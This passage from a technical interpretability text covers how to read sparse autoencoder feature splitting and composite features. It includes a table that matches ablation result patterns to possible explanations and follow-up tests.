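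The evidence is stronger if the split matches regions that the researcher defined beforehand and doesn't match other ways of dividing the same inputs. If the pieces have different write directions, the original feature probably merged two things that the model can write separately. If their write directions are nearly identical, the larger SAE has only separated the triggers, and later layers still create the difference in effects.

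A feature that doesn't split may still be composite. Zhang and colleagues show that a group of basic SAE features can isolate a concept exactly only if no other input lies inside the smallest convex shape containing all the concept's examples. If inputs from A and B are too intermingled in the model's internal space, no dictionary size will separate them. The plural feature might not split either, because it represents the same thing in both regions.

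The table starts from results that already account for sampling error, activation strength, token choice and replacement value.

| Pattern of results | Explanations still open | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Different tokens change, but they always fill the same role | One operation on a changing value, or several rules that favour the right answer | Change the value in the prompt and see whether the effect follows it |
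| Effects share a direction but differ in size | Compensation, shared content, normalisation, saturation, or a rule that applies mainly in one region | Freeze the normalisation scales, then compensating components, then try joint ablation |
| The difference disappears with stored normalisation scales | Rescaling of a uniform effect | Repeat on new prompts with the scales frozen |
| The difference disappears when compensating components are frozen | Unequal compensation | Freeze equally many unresponsive components as a control |
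| The difference disappears when a second feature is also ablated | Both features carry the same content | Replace the second feature with matched random ones |
| The effect is exactly zero in one region | Clipping, full compensation, shared content, or no role there | Reverse the sign of the edit, then try joint ablation |
| The difference follows another feature's presence | A conditional rule involving both features, or many weak interactions | Add and remove the other feature in both regions |
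| A larger SAE splits the feature along the same regions, and the pieces have different write directions | The smaller SAE merged two features | Ablate each piece separately |
| A larger SAE splits it along the same regions, but the pieces have similar write directions | Separate triggers, with later layers creating the difference | Find the layer where the effects diverge |
| A larger SAE does not split it along the regions, and the difference survives the other tests | A composite feature with shared content and several readers, or regions that an SAE can't separate | Find the readers and ablate them one at a time |
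| Effects are equal in every region | One rule, several triggers, hidden compensation, or a readout that misses the difference | Examine the triggers, record more outputs and freeze compensating components |
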